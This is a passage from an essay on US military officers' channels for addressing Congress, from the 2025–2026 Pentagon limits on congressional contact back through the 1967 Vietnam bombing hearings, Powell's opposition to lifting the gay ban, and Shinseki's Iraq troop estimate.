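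The destroyer was on a list for fiscal 2022, and some members of Congress wondered whether the Navy's official budget reflected its real priorities. They had reason to wonder, because a service that expects Congress to add a popular ship can leave it out of the budget and use the money for something less popular. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the lists in 2021 as a "flexibility option" for lawmakers. Senator Elizabeth Warren tried to repeal several of the requirements, arguing that the department's priorities "should be reflected in its budget". Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said in 2023 that he would support repeal.

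Warren's bill died in committee. In June 2026, a House member introduced another bill, *To amend title 10, United States Code* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would repeal some of the requirements. The GAO, Congress's audit office, has proposed a smaller change, in which Congress would clarify how officers should rank their items.

An officer who puts an item on the unfunded priorities list may still not get it. Senate appropriators recommended more than $20 billion for items on it in fiscal 2026, but the final law left most of them without full funding.

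The lists shrank sharply in 2026. Breaking Defense's *No unfunded requirements in FY27, say some services, COCOMs* puts the Army, Navy and Air Force lists at about $3 billion combined, all for construction. The Marine Corps, the Space Force and several combatant commands reported no unfunded requirements. They said the president's $1.5 trillion request, 44 percent more than the year before, covered their needs.

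The budget increase was probably large enough to explain the letters by itself. But the officers wrote them after the administration had dismissed many of their colleagues over the previous year, and a chief who was afraid to ask for more would have sent the same letter. A smaller budget would better test whether officers still feel free to list what it leaves out.

### The Hegseth–Feinberg memo

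Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, signed their memorandum on contact with Congress on October 15, 2025. A chief who uses section 151(f) only has to inform the secretary, but the memo requires approval from the legislative affairs office for all other official dealings with Congress. That includes answering a request for information or helping to draft a bill. The Department of War's stated reason was that unauthorized contacts, "no matter how well-intentioned", could undermine its priorities. It also began a 90-day review that required every office to list the people who worked with Congress and the systems it used to track contacts. The Associated Press reported that a second memo, two days later, set up a working group to define the rules further.

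Besides making some allowance for the inspector general, the memo keeps the comptroller's staff as the main contact for the appropriations committees, though they must coordinate with legislative affairs, and leaves the general counsel's existing authority in place. The most important exception for officers preserves any rights and obligations concerning communication with Congress that come from a statute or executive order. This exception covers three of the four legal channels.

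| Channel | Who can use it | Who starts the exchange | Position under the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations under section 151(f) | The eight members of the Joint Chiefs | The officer | No approval needed, but the officer must inform the secretary |
| Personal-views pledge | Officers who made it at confirmation | The committee | Approval needed to appear, because no statute backs the pledge |
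| Letters and other communications under section 1034 | Any service member | The service member | No approval needed |
| Unfunded priorities lists | Service chiefs and combatant commanders | Congress, by statute, every year | The duty remains, though the memo routes reports through legislative affairs |

The memo therefore most affects the informal contact that no statute protects, such as a general's private briefing or a staff officer's quick answer about a budget line.

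Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clamps down on military interactions with Congress* quotes a congressional aide who warned that the policy could backfire, because staff writing defense bills sometimes need an answer "within minutes", and if it arrives late, the bill may contain language that hurts the military. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said, "Congress decides who Congress will talk to". In CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress*, the senior Democrats on both armed services committees objected that the memo would delay information they needed for oversight.

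The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the review concerned internal processes and did not "change how or from whom Congress receives information". That is hard to believe, because the memo requires one office to approve every official interaction with Congress. A better argument for Hegseth would have been that a secretary has a legitimate interest in knowing what his department tells Congress, which Congress recognized in 1949 when it required the chiefs to inform him first. But requiring notice would have been enough to serve that interest, and requiring approval also lets his office delay or refuse.

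Congress pushed back with the defense act for fiscal 2026, which withheld some of the secretary's funds until the department met oversight requirements, according to a summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025).

The administration tightened its control further in March 2026, after the war with Iran began, when Hegseth wrote that the department would not support congressional travel to the Middle East command without his approval. Rogelberg (2026), in *Former Pentagon officials say Hegseth blocking senators from visiting Gulf bases*, reports that the department barred Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, from a base in Qatar and from meeting military leaders there. It also turned Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, away from a base around the same time.

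Such visits have let officers like General Clark speak to legislators away from Washington, and they can also lead to funding. Evelyn Farkas, a former Senate committee staff member, recalled a trip during the Iraq war after roadside bombs had hit American vehicles with armor that could not stop the blast. Members of both parties then worked to speed up production of better vehicles.

On November 16, 2026, the White House extended the approval requirement to testimony across the executive branch. A memo from White House Counsel Will Scharf requires every agency to consult the White House before any of its personnel agree to appear before a congressional committee. *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress* (Caputo, 2026) connects the memo with the investigations Democrats are promising when they take over both chambers in January. A White House official said the process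 would respect "reasonable requests" but not "baseless political attempts" to obstruct the administration.

Scharf's rule can conflict with the standard promises officers make to the Senate. Caine agreed to testify at the committee's request, but the White House can now tell him not to. A recommendation under section 151(f) avoids this problem because a chief can send it by letter instead of testifying.

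### The risk of dismissal

None of these laws prevents the president from removing a chief who addresses Congress. In 1867 Congress barred Andrew Johnson from removing Grant without the Senate's approval, but section 151 contains no such protection. Truman agreed to remove Admiral Denfeld less than three months after signing the 1949 clause. Section 1034 forbids reprisals, but an officer who suffers one has to complain to an inspector general, who cannot make the president keep a chief.

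The duty to inform the secretary could help a president stop a recommendation. Only members of the Joint Chiefs have the right under section 151(f), so a president who heard in time could dismiss the chief before the recommendation reached Congress. The chief could lawfully avoid this by writing to Congress minutes after telling the secretary, but that would make the notice almost worthless. A dismissed officer could still testify if a committee invited them, but no longer as the head of a service.

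The right does give a chief a good defense against a charge of insubordination. Prosecutors would struggle to court-martial a chief for making a recommendation that Congress had expressly allowed, and a president who dismissed the chief for it would have trouble claiming that the chief had broken a rule. That may embarrass a president who has to justify the dismissal, but it matters less if the president gives no reason. At Caine's hearing, Senator Jack Reed complained that the administration had never explained why it dismissed General CQ Brown, Caine's predecessor, or Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the chief of naval operations.

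Wicker also asked Caine whether witnesses and briefers would be safe from reprisal for what they told Congress. Caine answered, "They will, Senator." He could promise not to punish them himself, but he had no power to stop the president from firing them or him.

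## The Joint Chiefs, McNamara and the bombing of North Vietnam, 1967

In August 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should bomb North Vietnam harder. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the same senators that heavier bombing would do little good. President Lyndon Johnson knew how awkward such a hearing could be for a president, because as a senator he had chaired this subcommittee when it questioned Maxwell Taylor about Eisenhower's defense cuts.

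### Three years of argument over targets

American troops in South Vietnam were fighting communist forces that North Vietnam reinforced and supplied. On March 2, 1965, the United States began Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign against the North. Its aim, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history, was to put military pressure on the government in Hanoi "slowly and progressively". President Johnson and a few civilian advisers chose the targets over lunch on Tuesdays. They barred strikes on most of the area around Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and the Chinese border, partly because they feared a clash with China or the Soviet Union.

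The chiefs had wanted to bomb the North since early 1964, but at first they disagreed about when to start. *Chairmen in Crisis* (Poole and Andrade, 2013) describes how the heads of the Air Force and the Marine Corps called for immediate action that spring while the other three members preferred to wait, so McNamara did not pursue the matter. General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman later that year, got the chiefs to make joint recommendations, but Johnson was no readier to follow them. After a White House meeting in December, Wheeler told his colleagues that he had met "no disagreement in this paper at all except to the course of action recommended."

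According to the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967), the chiefs proposed 94 fixed targets soon after Johnson authorized the campaign, but he limited the first strikes to a small area in the south of the country. In 1966 American aircraft hit only 22 of the 242 targets on the chiefs' list. The officers complained that this slow pace gave North Vietnam time to scatter its fuel stocks and build up its air defenses, which had brought down more than 660 planes by August 1967.

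McNamara had come to think the bombing was failing. Osnos, in *McNamara in 67 Harrassed Puzzled*, calls McNamara's memo of May 19, 1967, his first written break with Johnson. That month McNamara proposed cutting back the bombing and concentrating it south of the 20th parallel, well below Hanoi. The chiefs unanimously rejected the idea as "militarily unsound", according to their official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the War in Vietnam, 1960–1968* (Cosmas, 2009).

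### Stennis calls the witnesses

Senator John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat, chaired the Preparedness Subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. When he heard reports of McNamara's proposal, he decided to hold hearings to head it off and press for a stronger bombing campaign, and he announced them on June 28. Members also complained that unnamed high officials were belittling the bombing in the newspapers, so at least some of the leaks that led to the hearings favored McNamara's side.

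The senators already knew what the chiefs thought before the hearings began. Stennis and his colleagues, including former Air Force secretary Stuart Symington, had believed for years that gradual bombing was ineffective. In July an Air Force colonel circulated a report about an investigative tour of Vietnam by two men from the subcommittee and the subjects that interested them. A copy went into Wheeler's files, so each side had a good idea of what the other would say.

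The hearings were closed, but the subcommittee released censored versions of most of the testimony. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who ran the bombing from Hawaii, testified first, on August 9 and 10. The commanders of his fleet and air forces followed. Moise gives the later dates in a bibliography of the war. Wheeler and the Air Force commander in Vietnam testified on August 16, and the Air Force and Navy chiefs, General John McConnell and Admiral Thomas Moorer, on August 22 and 23. McNamara was the only witness on August 25. On August 28 and 29 the senators heard General Harold Johnson of the Army, General Wallace Greene of the Marine Corps and a retired Air Force general.

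Sharp was the most direct, saying that the bombing had finally begun to hurt the enemy and that now was the time to attack Haiphong and the other ports. Wheeler was more careful. He defended the current level of bombing, suggested that more might be better and acknowledged that closing Haiphong raised political questions. When senators asked about the plan to stop bombing north of the 20th parallel, he declined to name McNamara as its author and said, "In my judgment the proposal is dead." Cosmas notes that Wheeler never went beyond Johnson's position.

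### Fifty-seven targets and one port

McNamara tried to show that he and the chiefs hardly disagreed. By August 25 the chiefs had recommended striking 359 of the 427 targets on the military's combined list, and the administration had approved 302 of those, or about 84 percent. McNamara argued that most of the remaining 57 were too minor to justify losing pilots, and that others risked a direct confrontation with the Soviet Union or China.

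These figures made the administration's record look better than it was. On August 9 Wheeler had counted 70 recommended targets still waiting for approval, and Johnson had approved many of the 302 only that month. Senators kept asking McNamara why he was now allowing strikes the chiefs had requested two years earlier. A railroad siding also counted the same as a major port. All the military witnesses said that closing or isolating Haiphong was the single most important step the United States could take against the North.

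McNamara's main argument was about supplies. North Vietnam imported about 5,800 tons of goods a day, perhaps 4,700 of them through Haiphong. If the United States closed the port, he said, ships could unload into small boats elsewhere along 400 miles of coast, and roads, railways and waterways from China could carry what the country needed. The North's transport network could carry many times what the war in the South required. He suggested that infiltration depended less on bomb damage than on how many men and supplies the communist forces in the South could absorb. Sharp had seen studies that found the roads and railways would be enough without Haiphong, but he told the senators, "I frankly do not believe it."

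The officers' best evidence came from a four-day truce at Tet, the lunar new year, in early 1967. While the bombing was paused, North Vietnam moved as many supplies as it would normally have moved in at least 38 days under attack. This is strong evidence that bombing slowed the traffic. But McNamara had claimed that even the slower traffic was enough to keep the war going, and the subcommittee conceded that "enough infiltration" was getting through for the enemy to continue fighting.

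The two sides also disagreed about American casualties. McConnell thought fewer Americans would have died in the South if Washington had put fewer limits on the bombing. He estimated that without any bombing the United States might have needed more than 800,000 additional troops. McNamara replied that he had seen no evidence that heavier bombing would have saved American lives in the South, and considerable evidence that it would not. Nobody could test either man's claims, because they concerned bombing policies the United States had not followed.

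Later that year the military tested part of the supply argument by attacking bridges and other targets around Haiphong. Defense intelligence analysts estimated in late September that the routes out of the port could carry 4,300 tons a day, down from 9,700 in May. Even after the bombing, the routes could carry nearly all of the 4,700 tons that McNamara said came in through the port. Cosmas thinks the estimate tends to support McNamara.

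### The subcommittee's report

The senators published their report on August 31, two days after the last witness testified. They sided with the officers on every major point. They called for closing Haiphong, striking "all meaningful targets with a military significance" and cutting more of the supply lines from China. They accused civilians of having "shackled the true potential of airpower". They endorsed civilian control but quoted their own 1962 warning about letting "unskilled amateurs" influence strategy and tactics.

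The senators based much of their case on the officers' unanimity. They wrote that "logic and prudence" required following professional military judgment when every officer agreed. But ten of the eleven witnesses were officers, and the senators had called no diplomats or intelligence analysts. Wheeler had also spent three years persuading the chiefs to present a united front. The officers did agree, since each argued for more bombing under questioning, but their agreement was weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would have been.

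The senators also called the issue one of "tactical details", which does not fit their main recommendation. Attacking a port full of Soviet ships could have widened the war, and they admitted that the Soviet or Chinese reaction was a "serious and legitimate question". By Chief Justice Chase's standard, choosing bombing targets was a matter for the president. The subcommittee could pressure Johnson but had no power to order strikes.

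### What Johnson did

Johnson approved a new group of 16 targets on the night of August 8, hours before Sharp began testifying. (Cosmas dates the approval to August 9, but the order went out at five minutes past midnight Greenwich time, when it was still August 8 in Washington.) Ten of the targets lay in the zone along the Chinese border that had been off limits. That month Johnson also approved 12 targets around Hanoi, including a bridge that carried the rail traffic from China.

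A *New York Times* story excerpted in Rolling Thunder Remembered's *13 August 1967 Special Edition the Air War a Political Brouhaha* attributed the decision to pressure from Congress. Cosmas likewise writes that Johnson added the Hanoi targets to reduce the impact of the hearings. But Sharp had been asking for targets near the Chinese border since June, and he and Wheeler were still narrowing the list in early August. The hearings therefore probably explain the timing of the approval better than the choice of targets.

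While the officers were calling for more pressure, Johnson was secretly trying to open peace talks. On August 19 he ordered a pause in strikes within 10 nautical miles of Hanoi, starting August 24, because two French intermediaries were about to carry a peace offer there. McNamara managed the effort from Washington. Nobody told Sharp the purpose of the pause, and he thought it made the United States look weak. Bad weather had left a backlog of approved targets, and when the skies cleared on August 20, American aircraft bombed heavily for three days. North Vietnam then canceled the visit, saying the raids made it unsafe.

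McNamara testified the day after the pause began. He later told former secretary of state Dean Acheson that he had given the senators "the truth, but not the whole truth." Acheson understood this to mean that McNamara was loyally presenting a bad situation as favorably as he could. The senators were judging the bombing limits around Hanoi without knowing that a peace initiative depended on those limits.

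The largest expansion of the bombing came two months later. On October 23, with the peace effort failing, Johnson lifted the pause around Hanoi and let the military attack Phuc Yen, the main base for North Vietnam's fighter jets. He approved 17 more targets on November 8 but still would not allow attacks on the port of Haiphong itself. The failed diplomacy explains the timing of these decisions better than the August hearings do, though Stennis's report had made it harder for Johnson to keep refusing.

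McNamara's break with Johnson began before the hearings. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Robert S. McNamara Announces He Will Resign as Secretary of Defense*, he already doubted the bombing in 1966, and in his May 1967 memo he told Johnson that the war was unwinnable. Cosmas concludes that this earlier advice and the testimony together convinced Johnson that McNamara had lost heart, and that Johnson then began looking for a way to replace him. On November 29, three months after the hearings, Johnson announced that McNamara would leave to run the World Bank. Critics cited in The Harvard Crimson's *Seven Years of McNamara* (1967) saw him as the last senior adviser urging restraint and feared that escalation would follow.

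The hearings hastened McNamara's exit but did not cause it alone. He had defended Johnson's refusal to bomb more, but he was so pessimistic about the campaign that he undercut the president's reasons for continuing it. The officers kept their posts, unlike Admiral Denfeld, who had lost his after testifying in 1949. Wheeler gained influence, and in October Johnson made him a regular guest at the Tuesday lunches.

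Wheeler's success did not last. Early in 1968 communist forces attacked across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, and in March Johnson restricted the bombing. He ended Rolling Thunder that autumn. Clodfelter, in *Air Power and Limited War*, judges that the campaign contributed little to Johnson's goal of a stable, non-communist South Vietnam. He partly blames Johnson's political controls, as the chiefs did, but also the air commanders' faith in destroying vital industries.

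### Did the chiefs agree to resign?

According to a story that circulated later, the chiefs were so angry after McNamara testified that they agreed to resign together. An official history from the Joint History Office does describe them as at odds with McNamara on many issues, including nuclear forces. Cosmas mentions reports that they came close to a mass resignation but does not say who started the reports. He adds that the surviving chiefs denied ever seriously considering it.

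The denials are not conclusive, because a chief who had promised to resign and then stayed would have had little reason to admit it. The timing is better evidence against the resignation story. McNamara testified on a Friday. The following Monday and Tuesday, Generals Johnson and Greene presented the chiefs' case to the same friendly senators, who endorsed it in their report that Thursday. If the chiefs had resigned that weekend, they would have given up their posts just as they were winning the argument in Congress.

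A mass resignation would also have been out of character for Wheeler. The historian H. R. McMaster, whom Poole and Andrade cite, depicted the chiefs of the Vietnam years as "five silent men" who failed to speak frankly to their civilian superiors. Poole and Andrade are more sympathetic, but they describe how Wheeler repeatedly scaled back the chiefs' requests in 1968 in the hope that Johnson would stay in the war. Wheeler did offer to resign in September 1967, but only because he had suffered a severe heart attack, and Johnson refused. The chiefs may still have talked about resigning in a heated conversation, but there is no good evidence that they agreed to do it.

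The testimony was a much milder challenge to the president than a joint resignation in wartime, which would have been close to an open revolt. Unlike the naval officers of 1949, the chiefs did not have to leak anything to get a hearing, because Stennis arranged it himself. For the same reason, they did not need the law that lets them approach Congress unasked. The officers still used the invitation to argue for a change in the president's policy, most openly when Sharp urged attacks on the ports. But they were answering senators who had called them because they wanted to hear that argument.

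## Officers against Clinton and Rumsfeld, 1993–2006

Bill Clinton promised in his 1992 campaign to end the ban on gay men and lesbians in the military. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the service chiefs openly opposed him. Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, sided with them. Like Senator Stennis in 1967, Nunn was a southern Democrat who used hearings against a Democratic president.

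### Powell, Nunn and the ban

The ban was a Defense Department rule, not a statute, so Clinton could lift it by order. The officers had no way to stop him, but Congress could by writing the ban into law.

Powell and the chiefs made their opposition known before Clinton took office. According to The Daily Beast's *When the Pentagon Top Brass Said No to the President*, Powell implied in November 1992 that he would resign unless he got his way. The article exaggerates when it calls this the only time in 240 years that anyone had trifled with civilian control, since it also mentions that Truman fired MacArthur for questioning his Korea policies. Powell was also not yet defying his commander in chief, because George H. W. Bush was president until January.

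Once in office, Clinton said "I intend to keep my commitment" before a two-hour meeting with the chiefs. But The Independent reported that someone had already leaked a memo in which his defense secretary, Les Aspin, suggested first spending six months consulting Congress and the military leadership.

Nunn did more damage than the leak. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Battle of the Ban* describes a Senate speech in which he listed unanswered questions about readiness, discipline and recruiting, and promised hearings in March. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton Faces Early Showdown On Ban on Gays* quotes his "strongly held view" that there was good reason for the existing policy. Hundreds of thousands of people called the White House and Congress, mostly to complain about Clinton's plan. The public was more evenly divided than the callers. In a January Gallup poll, 43 percent approved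 of lifting the ban and 50 percent disapproved.

On January 29, Clinton announced an agreement with Nunn and George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, after what he called a long conversation with the chiefs (Miller Center's *Press Conference on "Gays in the Military"* (1993)). The services would stop asking recruits about their sexual orientation, but the rest of the ban would stay while the administration worked out a policy. Clinton accepted roughly the delay that Aspin had proposed.

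The opponents' best witnesses appeared at the hearings. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, testified that introducing an openly gay soldier into a small unit "immediately polarizes that unit". According to Human Rights Watch, Powell also supported excluding people who were open about their sexual orientation.

Clinton presented the result to an audience of officers on July 19, saying he wanted them to hear his decision in person "because I respect you" (*Remarks Announcing the New Policy on Homosexuals in the Military*, 1993). Under the policy, soon known as "don't ask, don't tell", gay people could serve if they kept their orientation private. The next day the chiefs defended it before Nunn's committee against Republicans who thought it too lenient. Powell said it removed "an element of uncertainty, an element of friction" from the force.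 *Powell Defends, Nunn Praises Order on Gays* (Los Angeles Times) reports that Nunn said he hoped to write the policy into law, which Congress did that autumn.

The chiefs' opposition gave Nunn a military reason for defying his own party's president, and his committee wrote most of what they wanted into law. The New York Times' *Once in Thrall of 'the Generals,' Congress Now Gives the Orders* says that senior officers coordinated with Nunn. Clinton would have had trouble in Congress anyway, since Democratic leaders had warned him that support was thin. He had also never served in the military, so he could not answer Powell by pointing to his own record, as Eisenhower had done with Ridgway.

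Powell's defenders can say that he followed Eisenhower's rule by arguing before the decision and supporting it afterward. But Powell had helped to force the July decision on Clinton.

### Mullen asks for repeal

President Barack Obama wanted to let gay people serve openly, but he needed Congress to repeal the policy because it was now law. On February 2, 2010, Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he personally believed repeal was the right thing to do. His main argument was that a policy forcing people "to lie about who they are" damaged the military's integrity (Geidner 2010).

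Powell endorsed the new approach the next day. In a statement printed by The Advocate (2010), he said that "attitudes and circumstances have changed" and that the judgment belonged to the current military leaders, the commander in chief and Congress. Congress repealed the law that December.

Mullen took much less risk than an officer who opposes a president. Like General Bradley in 1949, he offered personal views that matched the administration's policy. His opinion was useful to Obama because senators had justified the law for 17 years by citing military judgment, and the country's senior officer now disagreed with them.

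Anyone who thinks Powell overstepped in 1993 has reason to be uneasy about Mullen too. Both used their military reputations to support one side of a political dispute that was partly about equal rights, and legislators deferred to them. But Mullen was speaking for a policy the president had already chosen, while Powell was helping senators block a president's policy.

### "Several hundred thousand soldiers"

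General Eric Shinseki, the Army chief of staff, had prepared much less when he contradicted an administration. On February 25, 2003, about three weeks before the invasion of Iraq, he and the other three service chiefs appeared at a hearing that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2003) had announced would cover the next year's defense budget. Carl Levin of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, asked him about "the magnitude of the Army's force requirement for an occupation of Iraq".

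Shinseki said he would have to rely on the commanders in the region for specific numbers. When Levin asked for a range, Shinseki estimated "what's been mobilized to this point", or "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". He said that Iraq was a large country with "ethnic tensions that could lead to other problems" and that help from allies would be useful.

Shinseki's estimate is less dramatic when read with his words about what the country had already mobilized, which most retellings leave out. The Independent reported that the United States and Britain would have at least 200,000 troops in the Gulf. Thomas White, the civilian secretary of the Army, later remembered Shinseki's figure as about 200,000. On that reading, Shinseki meant that a force about as large as the one gathering for the invasion would have to stay afterward.

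The administration had been planning on far fewer. Pentagon officials put the number closer to 100,000, according to a *New York Times* report reposted by Global Policy Forum.

Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, answered Shinseki on February 27 in testimony to the House Budget Committee. Without naming the general, he said that the estimate of several hundred thousand American troops was "wildly off the mark". The committee's transcript, *Department of Defense Budget Priorities for Fiscal Year 2004* (2003), records his reasons. He found it "hard to conceive" that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war. He said that northern Iraq had been fairly stable for 12 years without American ground forces, and that Iraq had no record of ethnic militias fighting one another as they had in Bosnia. He expected other countries, and Iraqis themselves, to supply many of the peacekeepers.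 He was also "reasonably certain" that Iraqis would welcome the Americans, because Iraqi-Americans in Detroit had told him so a week earlier.

Wolfowitz also insisted that nobody could predict what the occupation would need. This was a sensible reason not to give a number, but it should have made him equally cautious about rejecting Shinseki's. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the same mistake that day, telling reporters that the figure was "not knowable" and that several hundred thousand was "far from the mark".

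The American Interest's *The Numbers Racket* (2006), which is sympathetic to the administration, argues that Levin wanted a high troop estimate for political use. He had voted against authorizing the war, and a high estimate would make it look expensive. Shinseki seems to have understood the link between troop numbers and cost. When an aide reminded him before an earlier hearing that the administration considered the war's costs uncertain, he reportedly cut the aide off and said that the Army knew what it cost to send and feed soldiers.

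*Called to Testify* uses the exchange as an example of legislators' questions exposing disagreement between officers and their civilian superiors. Levin's question was proper whatever his motive, because Congress would have to pay for the occupation. Shinseki had not volunteered the number, and he was not responsible for the war plan, which belonged to General Tommy Franks. He gave a professional estimate when questioned, as senators ask senior officers to promise they will.

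### Where the numbers came from

Shinseki had commanded peacekeepers in Bosnia and reasoned from that experience. Brookings' *Shinseki vs. Wolfowitz*, written before the Iraq War, includes the calculation. NATO sent more than 50,000 troops to Bosnia, a country of fewer than 5 million people, or at least 10 troops for every 1,000 inhabitants. The same ratio in Iraq, with about 25 million people, gives at least 250,000 troops. Other precedents give very different results.

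| Occupation | Troops per 1,000 inhabitants | Equivalent force for 25 million Iraqis |
|---|---|---|
| Germany after 1945 | 100 | 2,500,000 |
| Bosnia and Kosovo, in a RAND study | 20 | 500,000 |
| Bosnia, 1995 | At least 10 | At least 250,000 |
| Japan after 1945 | 5 | 125,000 |
| Afghanistan, 2002 | Less than 1 | Under 25,000 |

Wolfowitz could therefore find a precedent too, and he had just seen the Taliban fall with very few American troops on the ground in Afghanistan. Most outside experts who gave an estimate also came closer to his view than to Shinseki's. Two researchers at the Army War College suggested about 100,000 troops, and a retired Army colonel told senators that 75,000 would be enough.

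It is unclear how much staff work lay behind Shinseki's figure. *The Shinseki Appointment* (Owens 2008) traces it to a study by the Army's Center of Military History that called for 470,000 troops. The American Interest credits the same office with an estimate of 100,000, reported in September 2002. There may have been two studies, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Owens also quotes a colleague at the Naval War College who found no extensive analysis supporting the number, and says Levin had to press Shinseki to give it.

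According to The American Interest, no government agency turned goals such as securing the borders into missions for particular units and then counted the units, which would have settled the argument. The plan assumed that the Iraqi army and civil service would surrender intact and keep working. In an interview for Frontline's *Thomas White*, White said of the administration's planners that "they assumed away the problem".

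### Did Rumsfeld fire Shinseki?

Shinseki retired on June 11, 2003, at the end of the normal four-year term. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president in 2004, told voters that the administration had retired him for asking for several hundred thousand troops. Many people still believe this, but the dates disprove it. FactCheck.org's *Distortions Galore at Second Presidential Debate* found that the *Washington Times* had reported the choice of his successor, General Jack Keane, in April 2002, ten months before the testimony. During the 2004 campaign the *Washington Post* wrote that officials had leaked the choice in revenge for Shinseki's position on troop levels, but it withdrew the claim two days later.

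The early leak did hurt Shinseki by making him a lame duck for more than a year. White said that relations between Shinseki and Rumsfeld were never good afterward. The two had already quarreled in 2001 over the size of the Army. Rumsfeld said publicly that Shinseki had not been out of line in giving his estimate, but he and Wolfowitz also rebutted it, which showed every other general what to expect for giving a similar one.

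White, the civilian who agreed with Shinseki, did lose his job. Wolfowitz called him the morning after the hearing to complain, and White replied that Shinseki was an expert who had a duty to answer. About a week later, White told Levin that he would give the same answer. Rumsfeld fired him late on a Friday that April. White believed that the troop estimate had marked him and Shinseki as disloyal, though he had also fought the Pentagon over a canceled artillery gun. He did not complain about the decision and said he would have fired Rumsfeld if their positions had been reversed.

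Shinseki used his farewell speech to thank the congressional committees that oversaw the Army, and he named Levin among their leaders (Shinseki (2003)).

### The retired generals of 2006

By 2006 American forces were fighting an insurgency in Iraq that the war's planners had not expected, and several retired generals publicly demanded that Rumsfeld resign. Time's *The Generals' Revolt* (2010) counts six that April, and press accounts from that month name them, though some accounts put the number of retired officers in the dozens.

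| Retired general | Earlier post | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Zinni, Marines | Head of Central Command, which covers the Middle East | Rumsfeld threw away years of planning for Iraq |
| Paul Eaton, Army | Trained the new Iraqi army, 2003–2004 | Rumsfeld was incompetent in strategy, operations and tactics |
| Gregory Newbold, Marines | Director of operations for the Joint Chiefs | Officials with no experience of war had invaded with "casualness and swagger" |
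| John Riggs, Army | Lieutenant general | Rumsfeld's civilians had created a "culture of arrogance" |
| John Batiste, Army | Commander of the 1st Infantry Division in Iraq | Poor leadership had prolonged the war |
| Charles Swannack, Army | Commander of the 82nd Airborne Division | Rumsfeld had failed in managing the war |

A *Vanity Fair* article described by Dilegge (2007) lists the Marine general Paul Van Riper among the six instead of Zinni. Van Riper had already told Salon (2004) that soldiers were dying because of the planners' "incompetence". *Vanity Fair* found that each man had acted separately, so "revolt" suggests more organization than there was.

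Zinni had the longest-standing complaint. Officers under his command had drawn up plans for Iraq in the late 1990s, and in 2004 he accused the Pentagon's leaders of "dereliction of duty" for failing to prepare, as Inter Press Service reported. In Government Executive's *Stakes high in battle between Rumsfeld, generals* (2006), he says his planners had known reconstruction would be "a huge and expensive task", but that Rumsfeld dismissed their work as "old and stale". The Pentagon had another warning from a 1999 war game, in which it estimated that securing Iraq would take hundreds of thousands of troops, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

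Riggs also had a personal grievance. The Washington Times (2006) reported that the Army had demoted him and forced him to retire in 2004 for letting a contractor do congressional liaison work reserved for government employees. Some retired officers thought the offense trivial, according to the paper. It also noted that the critics were a tiny minority of the country's roughly 9,000 active and retired generals and admirals.

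Other officers supported Rumsfeld. General Peter Pace, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended him in public. Richard Myers, Pace's retired predecessor, objected that it was not the military's job to judge its civilian bosses. Franks had already written in his memoirs that the lean invasion force was his own idea and that he had resisted pressure for both smaller and larger ones. General William Wallace, who led the Army's main corps in the invasion, said he had not asked for more troops because he might not have been able to supply them. Even White, who had no reason to protect Rumsfeld, agreed that Franks was content with the plan. This evidence weakens the charge that Rumsfeld refused troops his field commander wanted, but it doesn't rebut the complaint that he neglected what came after the invasion.

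The White House said that Rumsfeld was doing "a very fine job", and he told the radio host Rush Limbaugh, "This too will pass."

The generals made their case mainly in newspapers and on television. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, so no committee chairman had Nunn's or Stennis's reasons to help them. Senate Democrats eventually organized a hearing for them, and Eaton testified there on September 25, six weeks before the congressional elections. The Democrats could not compel Rumsfeld to testify.

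Shortly before the 2006 midterm elections, the *Army Times* and its sister newspapers, all privately owned, published an editorial titled "Time for Rumsfeld To Go". The Republicans lost both chambers of Congress on November 7, and President George W. Bush announced Rumsfeld's departure the next day. WBUR's *Donald Rumsfeld's Tenure* (2006) quotes an adviser in Iraq who said some senior officers there had hinted, "in a reserved way", that they would not miss him.

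The generals had demanded Rumsfeld's removal, but Bush had ignored them for seven months. Frontline's *Bush's War* attributes the removal to the election defeat, and the timing supports that. The generals may have helped Democratic candidates by making criticism of the war respectable, though nobody has shown how many votes this changed.

### What the surge proved about Shinseki's estimate

In January 2007 Bush ordered about 30,000 more troops to Iraq under General David Petraeus. Violence eventually fell, and many people concluded that Shinseki had been right. Rumsfeld had already partly conceded this in a 2006 briefing. AlterNet's *Rumsfeld Blames the Generals for Poor Pre-War Planning* (2008) quotes him as saying, "Now, it turns out he was right," though he added that the commanders had not asked for more troops.

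The surge is a poor test of Shinseki's estimate. At its peak the United States had about 170,000 troops in Iraq, well short of "several hundred thousand" unless Shinseki meant the 200,000 that White remembered. The troops also fought differently. Owens credits the surge's success partly to a new doctrine for fighting insurgents, which he says Shinseki and most other Army generals had rejected. He thinks Shinseki was at best "right for the wrong reasons", because he expected a humanitarian operation and not an insurgency. Owens is right about the surge but too hard on Shinseki, who had warned senators about ethnic tensions when Wolfowitz was playing them down.

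The Army also lacked the soldiers to keep such a force in Iraq for long. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2003 that the United States could not maintain the 180,000 troops it then had in and around Iraq much beyond March 2004. It could sustain up to 106,000 over the long term, at a cost of up to $19 billion a year (Government Executive's *CBO report shows military at 'breaking point,' Byrd says* (2003)). Shinseki did not say how long his force would need to stay. If he meant years, the country needed a bigger army or a different plan, and senators would have wanted to know that before the invasion.

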